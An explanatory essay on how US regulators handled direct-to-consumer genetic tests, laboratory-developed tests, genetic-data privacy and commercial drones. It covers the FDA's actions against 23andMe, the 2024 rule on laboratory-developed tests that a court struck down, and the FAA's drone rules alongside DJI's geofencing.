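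The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices in the United States, including test kits that manufacturers sell to hospitals. It also claimed authority over laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs, makes and uses, but for decades it used its enforcement discretion to exempt most of them from its requirements. According to the FDA's 2024 court filing, *Defendants' Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment*, that discretion never covered tests that people buy without a health professional's meaningful involvement. The FDA took no action against firms selling tests directly to consumers until 2010, so those firms had little reason to notice the difference.

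The consumer companies read a customer's DNA at hundreds of thousands of markers, which are points where people commonly differ. They then used other researchers' published studies to see which versions were more common in people with a disease. Each company chose its own markers for each disease and combined them with the average risk.

Two companies can read a man's DNA correctly and still give him different estimates of his disease risk. Suppose the average man has a 16% lifetime risk of prostate cancer. One company counts two markers, which multiply his risk by 1.2 and by 0.8, and tells him his risk is 15.4%, about average. Another also counts a third marker, which multiplies the risk by 1.4, and tells him his risk is 21.5%, well above average.

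### Letters from the states, then from the FDA

States acted first. By the spring of 2008 New York's health department had told more than twenty companies that they needed its permit to test New Yorkers. In June California ordered 13 companies to stop selling until they met its laboratory rules, which required a doctor's order for each test. California licensed 23andMe and a rival, Navigenics, that August. The licences covered who ran the laboratory and who ordered the test, but not whether the predictions were any good.

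Before May 2010, federal agencies had only warned consumers. That month Pathway Genomics announced plans to sell its kits through Walgreens, a pharmacy chain with thousands of shops. The FDA wrote to Pathway, and Walgreens dropped the plan within days. In June the agency told five more companies, including 23andMe, that their products were medical devices and needed FDA clearance. It also rejected a possible defence in advance, saying that 23andMe's service was not a laboratory-developed test because no single laboratory had both developed and used it.

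Pathway and Navigenics then switched to selling through doctors. By the comparison used earlier, this looks like clear regulatory arbitrage if the doctor merely signs a form, since the customer gets the same report from the same laboratory. It is less clear if the doctor explains the result or refuses to order a pointless test. The FDA's phrase "meaningful involvement" puts the boundary in about the right place, but it is hard to enforce.

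### One donor, four companies

That summer GAO, the congressional auditor, published the results of an undercover test of the industry. Kutz (2010) told Congress in *Direct-To-Consumer Genetic Tests* that investigators bought ten tests from each of four unnamed companies, for $299 to $999 apiece. Five donors each sent every company two samples, one with their true age, race and medical history and one with invented details. GAO then compared the predictions for 15 diseases, translating each company's wording into below-average, average or above-average risk.

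These are some of the results for donors who gave their true details.

| Donor | Disease | Company 1 | Company 2 | Company 3 | Company 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 37 | Leukaemia | Above | Below | Average | Not tested |
| Woman, 41 | Restless leg syndrome | Below | Above | Not tested | Average |
| Man, 48 | Prostate cancer | Average | Average | Below | Above |
| Man, 48 | High blood pressure | Average | Below | Above | Not tested |
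| Man, 63 | Heart attack | Average | Above | Above | Average |

Each of the five donors received conflicting predictions for 9 to 12 of the 15 diseases, for a total of 51 conflicts in 75 comparisons. The companies used different markers. For prostate cancer, for example, Company 1 looked at 5 markers and Company 4 looked at 18.

GAO's test was not a scientific study, as Kutz told Congress, and sorting predictions into three groups exaggerates small differences near the boundaries. Some of GAO's other examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because many people with average genes develop common diseases and the companies said their tests were not diagnostic. For example, no company put one donor's risk of an irregular heartbeat above average, although he had worn a pacemaker for 13 years to treat that condition.

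The companies' treatment of the invented profiles is harder to excuse. Most of the underlying research covered people of European descent, so one company gave a supposedly African American donor an applicable result for only 1 of the 15 diseases, and another gave a supposedly Asian donor results for 6. The companies asked customers for their race or ethnicity but did not plainly tell them before they paid how few results they would get. Two of the four companies gave refunds when asked.

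GAO also contacted 15 companies, including these four, and found fraudulent, deceptive or otherwise questionable marketing at 10 of them. One representative falsely claimed endorsements from famous athletes, and two companies offered to predict which sports a child would excel at.

*Comparison of Commercial Genetic-Testing Services in Korea with 23andMe Service* later found that 23andMe and two Korean services largely agreed in their readings of the DNA but disagreed on what it meant for disease. For lung cancer, no two services used any of the same markers.

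Two of the four companies GAO examined said that the industry was working on an agreed list of markers, which would have been a de facto standard. But every company also told GAO that its own tests were better than its rivals', and a shared list would have removed that selling point. Company 2 partly blamed the conflicting results on the lack of federal guidance.

At the hearing where Kutz presented these results, the subcommittee's chairman asked three companies to stop selling their tests until federal standards existed, according to MDedge's *Government Eyes Direct-to-Consumer Tests*. Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's devices centre, conceded that the agency should have acted sooner, the trade magazine MM&M reported. The FDA took another three years to stop the largest seller.

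### Applications, silence and a warning letter

23andMe applied to the FDA in July and September 2012 for clearance of several of its reports. It used the 510(k) procedure, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on sale, but nobody had lawfully sold anything much like 23andMe's device. The FDA asked for more data that autumn, and the company replied in January 2013 that it was finishing some studies and planning others. In March and again in May, the FDA told 23andMe that it considered the applications withdrawn.

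23andMe cut its price to $99 in December 2012 and began advertising on national television in the summer of 2013. By then it had stopped answering the FDA. The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2013), sent on 22 November, records more than 14 meetings and calls and hundreds of emails since July 2009, but no communication from the company since May. By November the website offered reports on 254 diseases and conditions. The FDA ordered 23andMe to stop marketing the service immediately.

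The agency was most worried about reports on drug response and on the BRCA genes, some versions of which greatly increase the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. A woman might have her breasts removed because of a false positive, and a patient might change the dose of a blood thinner without asking a doctor. The letter names no customer who had done either, but more than five years after the company began selling the tests, it had still not shown that they worked.

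In its reply, 23andMe (2013) admitted that it had not met the FDA's expectations "regarding timeline and communication", but it never explained the silence. A plausible reason is that the company was trying to reach a million customers, each of whom made its database more valuable to drug companies. It had also gone through four years of meetings without a penalty. Prosper, the lending site, had kept selling while an application was pending, but 23andMe kept selling after its applications had lapsed.

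23andMe stopped giving health reports to new American customers on 5 December 2013. It kept selling them ancestry results and their raw DNA data, and it paid the FDA no fine. Stanford Law School's *The FDA Drops an Anvil on 23andMe* (2013) described it as the only substantial company left in the business.

Both 23andMe and its customers found ways around the ban. In late 2014 the company launched its health reports in Canada and Britain, where regulators allowed them. American customers could upload their raw data to websites such as Promethease, which looked up each marker in the scientific literature for a few dollars. That was probably worse for them than the reports the FDA had stopped. In 2018 Tandy-Connor and colleagues at Ambry Genetics, a clinical laboratory, rechecked disease-related variants that 49 patients had found in raw data from consumer tests, and 40% of the variants were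 false positives. Patients whose doctors send them for a second test are not typical, and Ambry sells such tests, but an error rate that high is serious for anyone considering surgery.

### How 23andMe's tests became the template

23andMe went back to the FDA with a single test, which identifies carriers of Bloom syndrome, a rare inherited disorder. The agency authorised it in February 2015 through the de novo route, for devices of moderate risk that have no predecessor. When the FDA grants a de novo request, it also creates a category of device and sets conditions that every later product in that category must meet.

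In April 2017 the FDA authorised 23andMe's reports on the risk of ten conditions, including Parkinson's disease and late-onset Alzheimer's. It made firms test whether ordinary people understood the reports, and expected those tested to answer at least 90% of the questions correctly. It also decided that a company that had passed one review for this kind of report could add others without a new review each time. In March 2018 the FDA authorised a report on three BRCA variants but kept such cancer reports outside that exemption.

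A new entrant could now file a 510(k) and cite 23andMe's test as a predecessor, which 23andMe had lacked in 2012. In 2020, Ancestry, the largest seller of ancestry tests, received clearance this way for a report on a blood-clotting risk, and Helix, another genetics company, received it for a report on Alzheimer's. Ancestry had started its health service in 2019, before it had clearance, by having independent doctors approve customers' orders. It closed the service in early 2021.

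The authorisations made the reports more reliable but much narrower. 23andMe went from covering 254 conditions to a few dozen. Its BRCA report covered three of the more than a thousand variants known to raise the risk of cancer, and those three are most common in people of Ashkenazi Jewish descent. A woman from another background could get a negative result and still carry a dangerous variant. The FDA required 23andMe to tell customers this, but those who skip the explanation may be falsely reassured.

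23andMe shaped the standard that later bound its competitors, though not by over-complying. It ignored the regulator, was unable to sell its main product in the United States for almost two years, and then produced the evidence that became the model for that standard.

### Tests that laboratories make for themselves

Laboratory-developed tests spread much further without FDA oversight. When Congress created the modern system of device regulation in 1976, most were simple tests that a hospital laboratory made in small numbers for its own patients. By the 2020s large companies were running complex genetic tests for patients across the country and selling them as laboratory-developed. The FDA complained in its court filing that some were not even designed, made and used in one laboratory.

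The FDA had warned in 1996 that it might reconsider its approach. In October 2014 it published a draft plan to enforce device rules on laboratories over about nine years, starting with the riskiest tests. Laboratories and many hospitals objected, and the FDA shelved the plan after the 2016 election. In 2020 the health department, which oversees the FDA, decided that the agency could not require advance review of these tests without a formal rule. The next administration withdrew that policy in 2021. Congress considered bills to settle the matter but passed none.

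The FDA issued a formal rule on 6 May 2024. According to FDA's *Laboratory Developed Tests*, the rule added ten words to a definition, so that test products were devices "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory". MLO's *FDA takes action aimed at helping to ensure the safety and effectiveness* (2024) describes an accompanying policy to end the agency's general enforcement discretion over four years. But the agency planned not to require advance review of tests already on the market, provided that laboratories did not change them much. This let patients keep tests they relied on. It also let a laboratory that had used the gap keep its product, while a newcomer with an identical test would have to pay for a review. Prosper and LendingClub had similarly built their businesses before registration was an obstacle.

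Two laboratory associations sued the FDA. They argued mainly that a laboratory test is a professional service, because a doctor sends a sample, trained staff analyse it and the doctor receives a result, without anyone selling or delivering a device. The FDA replied that a test is a set of physical components, such as chemicals and instruments, that work together to produce a result, and that it remains a device even if the laboratory charges for the result instead of the components. The associations also argued that Congress had chosen to regulate laboratories through the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), under which a different federal agency certifies them. The FDA's view was that CLIA governs how well a laboratory performs a test, while device law governs whether the test's design is sound.

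On 31 March 2025 Judge Sean Jordan of the federal court in eastern Texas ruled for the laboratories and struck down the rule, five weeks before its first stage was due to take effect. The government did not appeal (Levenson, 2025), and in September the FDA restored the old wording of its regulation.

Enforcement discretion usually carries the risk that an agency's next head will start to enforce, but that never happened with laboratory-made tests. By the time the FDA issued its final rule in May 2024, the industry had been investing for decades and was ready to pay for a lawsuit. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies on what a statute means. If the FDA had written the same ten words in 1996, it would have faced fewer opponents and a more deferential court.

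### Were laboratory-made tests worse?

The FDA told the court that it had found tests with many false positives or false negatives, tests for the same condition that gave varying results, and tests that measured something with "no clear relevance" to the disease. One of the 20 cases it published in 2015 concerned a variant of the KIF6 gene. Laboratories sold a test for the variant to show who would benefit from statins, the cholesterol drugs, until large studies found that it made no difference. The agency conceded that the evidence did not mean every laboratory made bad tests. The FDA collected these examples to support its case, so they show that harm can happen but not how often.

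Proficiency testing gives a better idea of the error rate. An organiser sends identical samples with known answers to many laboratories and checks their results. In *Comparison of Laboratory-Developed Tests and FDA-Approved Assays for BRAF, EGFR, and KRAS*, Kim, Bartley and colleagues analysed 6,897 such results for three genes that guide cancer treatment. Laboratory-made and FDA-approved tests were both more than 97% accurate, and neither was consistently better on rare variants.

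More than 60% of the laboratories using an approved kit said they had adapted it, for example to accept other kinds of tissue, which legally turned it into a laboratory-developed test. The "approved" results therefore came largely from modified kits, so one would expect the two groups to have similar results. Kim and colleagues' result is still awkward for the FDA, because it suggests that doctors need laboratories to depart from what the agency approved.

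Studies that compare an unmodified approved test with laboratories' own tests sometimes find a small gap in performance. *The Clinical and Economic Impact of Inaccurate EGFR Mutation Tests* uses data from a trial in lung cancer, where patients with a mutation in the EGFR gene can take a drug that targets it. Among patients with the mutation and a usable result, the approved test detected 98.1% of mutations and the laboratories' tests 96.8%. The laboratories' tests also failed to give a usable result more often, for 15.6% of samples against 8.9%. These figures come from a study meant to validate the approved test, so they may overstate its performance.

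*Diagnostic Quality Assurance Pilot* (Allen, Aronson and colleagues, 2021) describes another project, in which a group that included drug companies, insurers and cancer specialists sent engineered samples to volunteer laboratories and compared their results with the specifications of an approved colon cancer test. Most laboratories matched the test, but others made errors, several of which the organisers traced to the software that interprets the DNA sequence. Laboratories that volunteer for such a check are probably better than average, so performance is likely to vary more across all laboratories. Some kinds of variant are also hard to read. In *Proficiency testing of standardized samples*, a study of blood cancer tests, laboratories missed 6.5% of the variants, most often because of one gene with a difficult sequence.

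The proficiency studies don't address the KIF6 problem. A laboratory could read that variant perfectly, score 100% in a proficiency test and still sell a worthless result. Specialists call the accuracy of the reading analytical validity and the link between the reading and the disease clinical validity. The Korean comparison of consumer services also found a gap between the two. The proficiency studies are good evidence that reviewing each laboratory's test would fix few errors for well-understood cancer genes, but they provide no such evidence for a new test that rests on a doubtful theory.

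The blood-testing start-up Theranos offered most of its finger-prick tests as laboratory-developed tests and sold them in Walgreens shops from 2013. Federal inspectors working under CLIA found serious faults at its California laboratory in late 2015, and in 2016 the company voided two years of results from its own machines. By the time inspectors found the problems under existing law, patients had received tens of thousands of unreliable results.

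### New York's own approval scheme

CLIA inspectors do not judge whether a result predicts disease, but New York had already closed most of this gap. Any laboratory in the country that tests samples from New York needs a state permit and must submit its own tests for approval. Allen and colleagues report that the state's requirements include evidence of clinical validity and regular proficiency testing.

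National laboratories rarely want to offer one version of a test in New York and another elsewhere, so patients in other states also get tests that New York has approved. The state health department lists approved tests on its website, where doctors can see that a test passed. It does not publish its reviews or laboratories' proficiency scores, so doctors cannot tell how well the test did.

The FDA trusted the scheme enough to plan, in its 2024 policy, not to require its own advance review of tests that New York had approved. State approval would then have counted nationwide. The ruling ended that plan, but a laboratory with New York's approval can still tell hospitals and insurers that an independent reviewer has examined its evidence. As with New York's licence for crypto exchanges, the approved laboratories may be better partly because weak ones never apply.

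### What companies promised about customers' DNA

Health claims at least had a regulator that could step in, but privacy had almost no oversight. Two of the companies in GAO's investigation told a caller that she could secretly test her fiancé's DNA, a practice that 33 states restrict. The federal medical privacy law covers hospitals and insurers but usually not consumer testing firms, and the FDA does not regulate ancestry tests. Most of the industry was left to regulate itself, according to *The law of genetic privacy*.

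Companies that sell genetic tests to consumers have been uneven in telling customers how they handle genetic data. Laestadius, Rich and Auer (2017), in *All Your Data (Effectively) Belong to Us*, compared the websites of 30 American companies with international guidelines on telling customers how a firm stores, shares and reuses their data, and found that the companies did not consistently meet them. Hazel and Slobogin (2018) surveyed 90 companies in *Who Knows What, and When?* and found that roughly four in ten had no readily accessible policy on genetic data. Hendricks-Sturrup and Lu (2019), in *Direct-to-Consumer Genetic Testing Data Privacy*, point out that many customers would have struggled to read the policies that did exist. Neither of the first two studies tested whether companies followed their published policies.

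Two events in 2018 made the subject urgent. In April, California police arrested a man for a series of murders in the 1970s and 1980s after uploading crime-scene DNA to GEDmatch, a public genealogy site, and finding his distant relatives. On 25 July, the drug company GSK said it would invest $300 million in 23andMe and use its customers' data to look for new medicines.

Six days later the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank with corporate funding, published a code of best practice written with 23andMe, Ancestry and other companies. Firms that supported it promised to ask for separate consent before passing a person's genetic data to others, including employers and insurers, and to let customers delete their data and have their samples destroyed. They also promised to give data to the police only when the law compelled them, and to report each year how often that happened. The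 code was voluntary, like the online privacy codes of the 1990s, and did not provide for audits.

FamilyTreeDNA, a genealogy company in Houston, was among the supporters. In January 2019 BuzzFeed News revealed that the company had been testing crime-scene samples for the FBI and letting agents search its database for relatives without a court order. It had changed its terms the month before without telling customers. Its founder apologised for the secrecy but defended the work, and said agents saw only what any customer could see. The company's only penalty was removal from the Future of Privacy Forum's list of supporters, which happened only because a journalist had found out.

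FamilyTreeDNA then let customers opt out of police searches, but opting out does not help their relatives. Erlich and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2018 that a database of 1.3 million people, about the size of MyHeritage's at the time, would contain a third cousin or closer for about 60% of Americans of European descent. Most of the people such a search can identify never bought a test, so a code based on customers' consent does not protect them.

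Several states made the code law. In 2019, 23andMe and Ancestry formed the Coalition for Genetic Data Protection, which lobbied for laws like it. In 2021 Utah, Arizona and California passed laws that require separate consent for sharing data and give customers a right to delete it, and other states followed. The companies had good reason to want these laws, since they already did most of what the laws required, and one broadly similar set of rules was cheaper to follow than fifty different ones. Utah's law also lets only the attorney general enforce it, so customers cannot sue under it.

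### Who got the data when 23andMe failed

A company's promises about customer data matter most when the company is in trouble. In 2023 hackers used passwords stolen from other websites to enter about 14,000 accounts at 23andMe. They then used a feature that links customers with their relatives to reach information about 6.9 million people. The company had offered a second login step but required it only after the breach. Its sales were also falling, since most people need a DNA test only once.

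When 23andMe filed for bankruptcy on 23 March 2025, its most valuable asset was the data of about 15 million customers. Its privacy policy already allowed it to transfer their information in a bankruptcy sale. Two days before the filing, California's attorney general had urged residents to delete their data, and by June about 1.9 million customers had asked the company to delete theirs.

Regeneron, a drug company, won the first auction for 23andMe with a bid of $256 million. The bidding then reopened, and TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit set up by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, won with $305 million. In June, 27 states and the District of Columbia sued to stop any sale without each customer's express consent. The law professor the court had appointed to protect customers' privacy also recommended asking for consent.

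The state laws that had grown out of the industry's code restricted the disclosure of genetic data to third parties. 23andMe and TTAM therefore agreed that 23andMe would move the data into a new subsidiary, which TTAM would then buy. On paper, no third party received the data, but customers' data still ended up with a new owner, as it would have in an ordinary sale.

Judge Brian Walsh approved the sale on 27 June, and it closed in July. TTAM promised to keep the existing privacy policy, honour requests for deletion and set up a privacy advisory board. Customers therefore kept the rights they had been promised, partly because the person who had made the promises ran the winning bidder. Those who wanted to leave had to delete their accounts themselves, and doing so did not remove their data from research that 23andMe had already completed.

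## Commercial drones before and after the 2016 US rules

A badly flown commercial drone can injure a bystander or hit a helicopter, whereas a bad genetic test mostly harms the customers who buy it. Yet the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, did not publish rules for small commercial drones until June 2016. For nine years before that, it maintained that businesses needed its permission to fly drones, and many flew without it.

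The FAA set out its position in a two-page policy notice, *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in the National Airspace System* (2007), under which nobody could fly an unmanned aircraft without specific authority. Hobbyists had that authority under 1981 guidance on model aircraft, which advised them to stay below 400 feet and away from spectators. Businesses could not rely on the guidance, though the FAA knew that some did. Businesses needed an airworthiness certificate, which declares an aircraft fit to fly. The FAA was issuing only experimental certificates for drones, and these did not allow flights for payment.

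In effect this was a ban. A hobbyist could photograph a house with a small drone, but under the FAA's reading of the law, an estate agent could not do the same to advertise the house. It was unclear whether a court would agree, because the FAA had announced the ban in a policy notice without following the formal procedure that makes a rule binding.

In 2012 Congress told the FAA to integrate drones into the airspace by September 2015. In February 2014 the Transportation Department's inspector general told Congress that the FAA would miss that deadline (Scovel, 2014), and it did.

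### The Pirker case

On 17 October 2011 Raphael Pirker, a Swiss drone pilot, flew a foam-winged aircraft weighing under five pounds around the University of Virginia to shoot paid aerial video of the campus and its medical centre. According to the FAA, he flew at heights from 10 to 1,500 feet, through a tunnel with cars in it, within about 100 feet of an active heliport, and straight at a person on the pavement, who had to dodge. In June 2013 the agency fined him $10,000, its first fine for reckless drone flying.

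The FAA charged Pirker under an old rule against operating "an aircraft" carelessly or recklessly, not with flying commercially. Pirker argued that his machine was a model aircraft, which the rule did not cover. On 6 March 2014 Patrick Geraghty, a judge at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which hears appeals against FAA fines, agreed. He reasoned that if every flying object were an aircraft, the FAA could regulate paper planes, and he dismissed the case.

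Businesses took the ruling to mean much more. Dillow (2014) wrote in *Judge*, an article for Fortune, that the utilities, estate agents and wedding photographers who had been waiting for permission had never needed it. But the FAA appealed the next day, which suspended the ruling until the full board could decide, according to GPS World's *FAA Enforcement Action Dimissed against Commercial Drone User* (2014). Anyone who started a drone business because of the ruling risked the board reversing it.

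The FAA won the appeal in November. In NTSB's *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014), the board noted that federal law defines an aircraft as any device used for flight in the air, with no exception for small or unmanned ones. It sent the case back for a hearing on whether Pirker had been reckless, but he settled before one was held. He paid $1,100 in January 2015 and admitted nothing, according to AIN's *Pirker, FAA Settle Penalty for Alleged Unsafe Drone Operation* (2015).

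The board did not decide whether a business needed permission to fly a drone if it flew carefully, and it said the 2007 notice did not settle the case. But if a drone is an aircraft, the rules requiring certificates for aircraft and their pilots presumably apply to it. After November 2014, a commercial operator could be sure that the FAA could punish reckless flying, and had good reason to think it could also punish flying without permission, even when the flying was careful.

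### Flying anyway

Firms had started using drones commercially before the courts ruled. By March 2014, drones had filmed scenes for *The Wolf of Wall Street* and sporting events for ESPN, inspected oilfield equipment, mapped farmland and photographed homes for sale, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge's Refusal to Fine Drone Operator Seen Spur to More Commercial Flying* (2014). The FAA had not yet issued a commercial permit outside the Arctic, and it insisted there were "no shades of gray" in its rules.

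The risk of a fine was small. By April 2016 the FAA had started 30 enforcement actions against drone operators and collected $22,805, or less than $1,300 for each of the 18 closed cases, according to the Transportation Department inspector general's audit *FAA Lacks a Risk-Based Oversight Process for Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016). Over the same period it sent at least 625 letters explaining the rules to people who had broken them. The FAA preferred education to punishment, and it often could not find the pilot.

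The biggest case involved SkyPan, which took aerial photographs for corporate clients and flew drones over New York and Chicago between 2012 and 2014. The FAA proposed a fine of about $2 million in 2015 and settled for $200,000 in January 2017 (Vanian 2017, *Aerial Photography Company Settles With FAA Over Illegally Flying Drones*). Pirker had also settled for roughly a tenth of what the FAA first demanded.

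### Asking permission

The 2012 law also let the FAA exempt individual operators before it wrote any rules. The agency granted its first commercial exemptions under this power, known as Section 333, in September 2014. It argued that exemptions would discourage illegal flying by giving lawful operators a competitive advantage.

At first the FAA reviewed each application in detail, which took up to 215 days. In 2015 it began quickly approving requests that closely resembled earlier ones, and the number granted each month rose from 34 in March to 314 in May. The FAA's *Section 333 Authorizations Granted* eventually listed 5,541 approvals. About 90% of the first 3,000 or so companies to receive an exemption had fewer than ten employees and less than $1 million in annual revenue, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *AUVSI Releases Interactive Analysis of Commercial UAS Exemptions* (2016).

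An exemption holder had to fly the drone by day, within the pilot's sight, and away from airports and bystanders. The pilot needed a licence to fly crewed aircraft, which takes months and thousands of dollars to earn. A photographer who ignored the FAA could therefore undercut one who obeyed it. Exemption holders had an advantage only with clients who asked to see the paperwork. Large companies with lawyers and insurers probably did, but someone selling a single house may not have.

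The FAA did not check whether exemption holders met their conditions. The auditors found an operator who had flown a mile from a major airport and said he had not read his exemption. Another holder regularly flew at night, which its exemption forbade, and its monthly reports to the FAA showed these flights. For four months the reports went to one FAA office and did not reach the inspectors, who learned of the flights only when one of them asked for the file after a complaint. Many holders had applied through lawyers, so the FAA had only the lawyers' addresses.

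### Testing abroad

Amazon could not easily fly drones in secret, and in July 2014 it asked the FAA for permission to test delivery drones outdoors in the United States. In March 2015 the FAA gave it an experimental certificate that allowed flights for development and crew training. Paul Misener, an Amazon executive, told a Senate subcommittee that month that the drone it covered was already obsolete and that no other country had made Amazon wait more than a month or two. The company was by then testing in British Columbia, close to the American border. In December 2016 it made its first drone delivery to a customer, near Cambridge in England.

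This was a mild case of regulatory arbitrage. Canadian and British regulators had approved the flights, and Amazon, unlike Binance, was not using foreign rules to reach American customers. It could not have done so, because drones delivering to American homes have to fly through American airspace. Amazon did not begin drone deliveries in the United States until late 2022.

### What the 2016 rule kept

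The FAA published its small drone rule in June 2016, nine months after Congress's deadline, and it took effect on 29 August. The rule, which covers drones under 55 pounds, kept most of the limits in the exemptions.

| | Exemptions | 2016 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | FAA approval for each operator | None for flights within the rule |
| Pilot | Licence to fly crewed aircraft | Knowledge test for drone pilots |
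| Height | 200 feet, raised to 400 in March 2016 | 400 feet, or more close to a tall structure |
| Time and distance | By day, within sight | The same, unless the FAA grants a waiver |
| Bystanders | Keep away from them | Do not fly over them without a waiver |
| Airports | Stay 2 to 5 nautical miles away, depending on the airport | Get permission to enter controlled airspace |

The new pilot requirement mattered most to small firms. A photographer could now qualify by studying for a test, so companies that had hired licensed pilots lost much of their advantage over newcomers. The rules for online lending and laboratory testing had favoured firms already in business, but early compliance in the drone industry mainly gave firms a head start of up to two years.

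After the 2016 rule, operators who wanted to fly in ways it did not allow applied for waivers, much as they had earlier applied for exemptions. In the rule's first months, the FAA received over 1,000 applications to fly at night, over people or beyond the pilot's sight, and granted over 300, according to TV Technology's *IG Audits FAA Over Drone Waiver Process*. A rule that took effect in 2021 allowed some flights at night and over people without a waiver, but flying beyond the pilot's sight still needed individual approval.

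### DJI's no-fly zones

While the FAA was approving operators one by one, DJI, the leading manufacturer, was restricting where its customers could fly. The Chinese company made the drones named in 71% of American commercial approvals by November 2015. It had introduced no-fly zones in 2013, when no American or European regulator required them.

This kind of restriction is called geofencing. The drone finds its position by GPS and compares it with a stored map of restricted areas. The app warns the pilot when the drone is near one. The motors will not start inside the most sensitive areas, and a drone that approaches from outside stops at the boundary. The system depends on GPS and an up-to-date map, so a pilot can get past it by blocking the signal.

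DJI extended the zones after one of its drones crashed in the grounds of the White House on 26 January 2015. Within two days the company announced an update that would ground its drones within 15.5 miles of downtown Washington and add zones around more than 10,000 airports (Kedmey, 2015). A spokesman said in AVweb's *Drones Programmed to Avoid Airports and the White House* that the update "was in the works for a while" and that DJI had brought it forward.

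That November DJI announced a version that added temporary restrictions, such as those over forest fires and stadiums (Leswing, 2015, *Why Your Drone Can’t Fly Near Airports Anymore*). Pilots with a legitimate reason to fly could unlock some zones by verifying their identity with a phone number or credit card, so that DJI could trace them if anything went wrong. A later version replaced the circles around airports with three-dimensional "bow tie" zones that followed the paths of aircraft taking off and landing.

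### Why DJI did it unasked

Geofencing cost DJI little, because the company had to write software and maintain a map, while the inconvenience fell on customers who wanted to fly in blocked areas. DJI also had more to gain than any rival because its drones made up most of the market. A drone that flew into an airliner would probably be a DJI drone, and blocking DJI's products alone would prevent many of the flights that made politicians want a law. Unlike the five equal firms in the earlier example, DJI was therefore big enough to lower the probability of a rule by itself.

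After pilots reported drones close to airliners at John F. Kennedy Airport on three consecutive days in August 2015, Senator Chuck Schumer proposed requiring geofencing in every drone sold in America, but the proposal stalled. Kevin Pomfret, a lawyer who specialised in drones, told Leswing that the industry's response might "hold off on draconian legislation".

The timing partly supports this explanation. DJI said it had been developing its November 2015 system since the summer, when the incidents at Kennedy were in the news. But it introduced its first zones two years before the proposal, so a desire to head off a law can better explain why DJI expanded the system than why the system began. DroneXL (2025) reported that Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, later said the company started the system when drones reached ordinary shops before regulators were ready.

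Another drone maker, 3D Robotics, introduced geofencing in the same week as DJI's 2015 announcement. Smaller firms praised the idea but had not fully adopted it. Geofencing became a de facto standard mainly because DJI was so large, and a drone bought in those years probably had it.

Regulators adopted only part of the idea. The European Union required many new drones to have "geo-awareness", which warns a pilot about a restricted area but need not stop the flight. The FAA never required manufacturers to block flights. It chose instead to identify pilots through a rule called Remote ID, which requires each drone to broadcast an identifying number and its position.

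### Why DJI removed the block

On 13 January 2025, DJI stopped blocking flights in the United States. Its apps began to show the FAA's map and turned the old no-fly zones into "enhanced warning zones", which alert the pilot but let the drone take off (DJI, 2025). DJI had made the same change in Britain, Germany, France and Belgium a year earlier.

DJI published a longer defence of its decision within days. It argued that aviation regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight and that none had made geofencing compulsory in more than a decade. It also said that its zones followed international airport standards, which did not always match the FAA's map. Pilots with instant FAA approval to fly near an airport still had to wait for DJI staff to unlock the drone, which was a serious problem for fire crews and police. DJI said it had seen no evidence of greater risk in Europe since the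 change there.

According to PetaPixel's *DJI Says Getting Rid of No-Fly Zones Will Aid Emergency Services* (2025), Welsh added that a light aircraft will still take off when its pilot is heading for forbidden airspace, and that geofencing "was never going to stop a bad actor".

The best-known critic was Brendan Schulman, who had been Pirker's lawyer and then DJI's head of policy. He wrote that there was "substantial evidence" that geofencing had contributed to aviation safety, and he worried most about pilots who know little about airspace, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025). This answers Welsh's point about bad actors, because the block would probably have stopped a new owner near an airport, even though a determined pilot could always get round it. The comparison with a light aircraft is also weak, because its pilot has trained for months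 and a drone's owner may have had no training.

Engadget also pointed out that Remote ID can be switched off on drones weighing less than 250 grams. A drone that light had just damaged the wing of a plane fighting wildfires in Los Angeles, putting the plane out of service. The collision was good evidence that light drones can be dangerous, but it happened days before DJI lifted its geofencing block, so it reveals little about geofencing.

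Neither side produced figures. DJI's European evidence covered a year at most, and it is hard to know how many flights a geofence prevents because pilots who give up leave no record.

DJI denied that politics had influenced the change, though it faced a possible ban on new US sales over security concerns about Chinese technology. The calculation that explains why it adopted geofencing can also explain why it stopped. By 2025 regulators had settled on Remote ID, so mandatory geofencing was unlikely. Geofencing could not protect DJI from a ban based on where its drones came from, and it still annoyed customers. No law required DJI to keep the block, just as none required AI companies to keep some of the voluntary safeguards they have since withdrawn.

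### How many flights break the limits

For years the main evidence of illegal drone flying was reports from airline and private pilots. The inspector general's office analysed 1,411 sightings from November 2014 to January 2016, and in 71% of them the drone was reported at or above 400 feet. The FAA had not verified the reports, and pilots who spend most of a flight well above 400 feet are unlikely to see drones that stay low. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how drones are usually flown.

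Detection equipment gives a better sample. In 2018 Ryan Wallace and colleagues at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University placed a DJI AeroScope receiver near Daytona Beach International Airport in Florida for 13 days. The device reads a DJI drone's position from the radio signals the drone sends to its controller. It recorded 192 flights by 73 drones. About one flight in five went above the maximum height shown for that spot on the FAA's maps, which set lower ceilings close to runways.

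Most pilots stayed low enough, even near an airport. DJI's geofencing was in force but did not prevent these flights, partly because its zones covered less ground than the FAA's maps. The study could not detect other makers' drones or home-built ones, whose pilots may behave differently. It also covered less than two weeks in one city.

Remote ID was supposed to make such measurements routine and help the police find offenders. The FAA required pilots to comply by September 2023, then used its enforcement discretion to give them until March 2024. In June 2024, GAO found that many local police forces knew little about Remote ID and that the FAA had no timetable for giving them a way to look up a drone's owner. An officer with a receiver can read a drone's number, but without the owner's name may have to find the pilot on foot.

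This weakens DJI's argument that Remote ID had made its geofence unnecessary. A commentator in Commercial UAV News thought compliance among owners of older drones was "likely low" and advised airports and police not to rely on Remote ID alone. This is only an opinion, but someone who ignores airspace rules has little reason to buy a transmitter for an old drone.

### Flying beyond the pilot's sight

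The 2016 rule did not cover flights beyond the pilot's sight, including those many companies wanted most, such as delivering parcels and inspecting long pipelines. Companies have since made such flights under waivers and other individual approvals. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Badgi (2026) argued that a general rule allowing them could transform logistics, inspection and emergency response.

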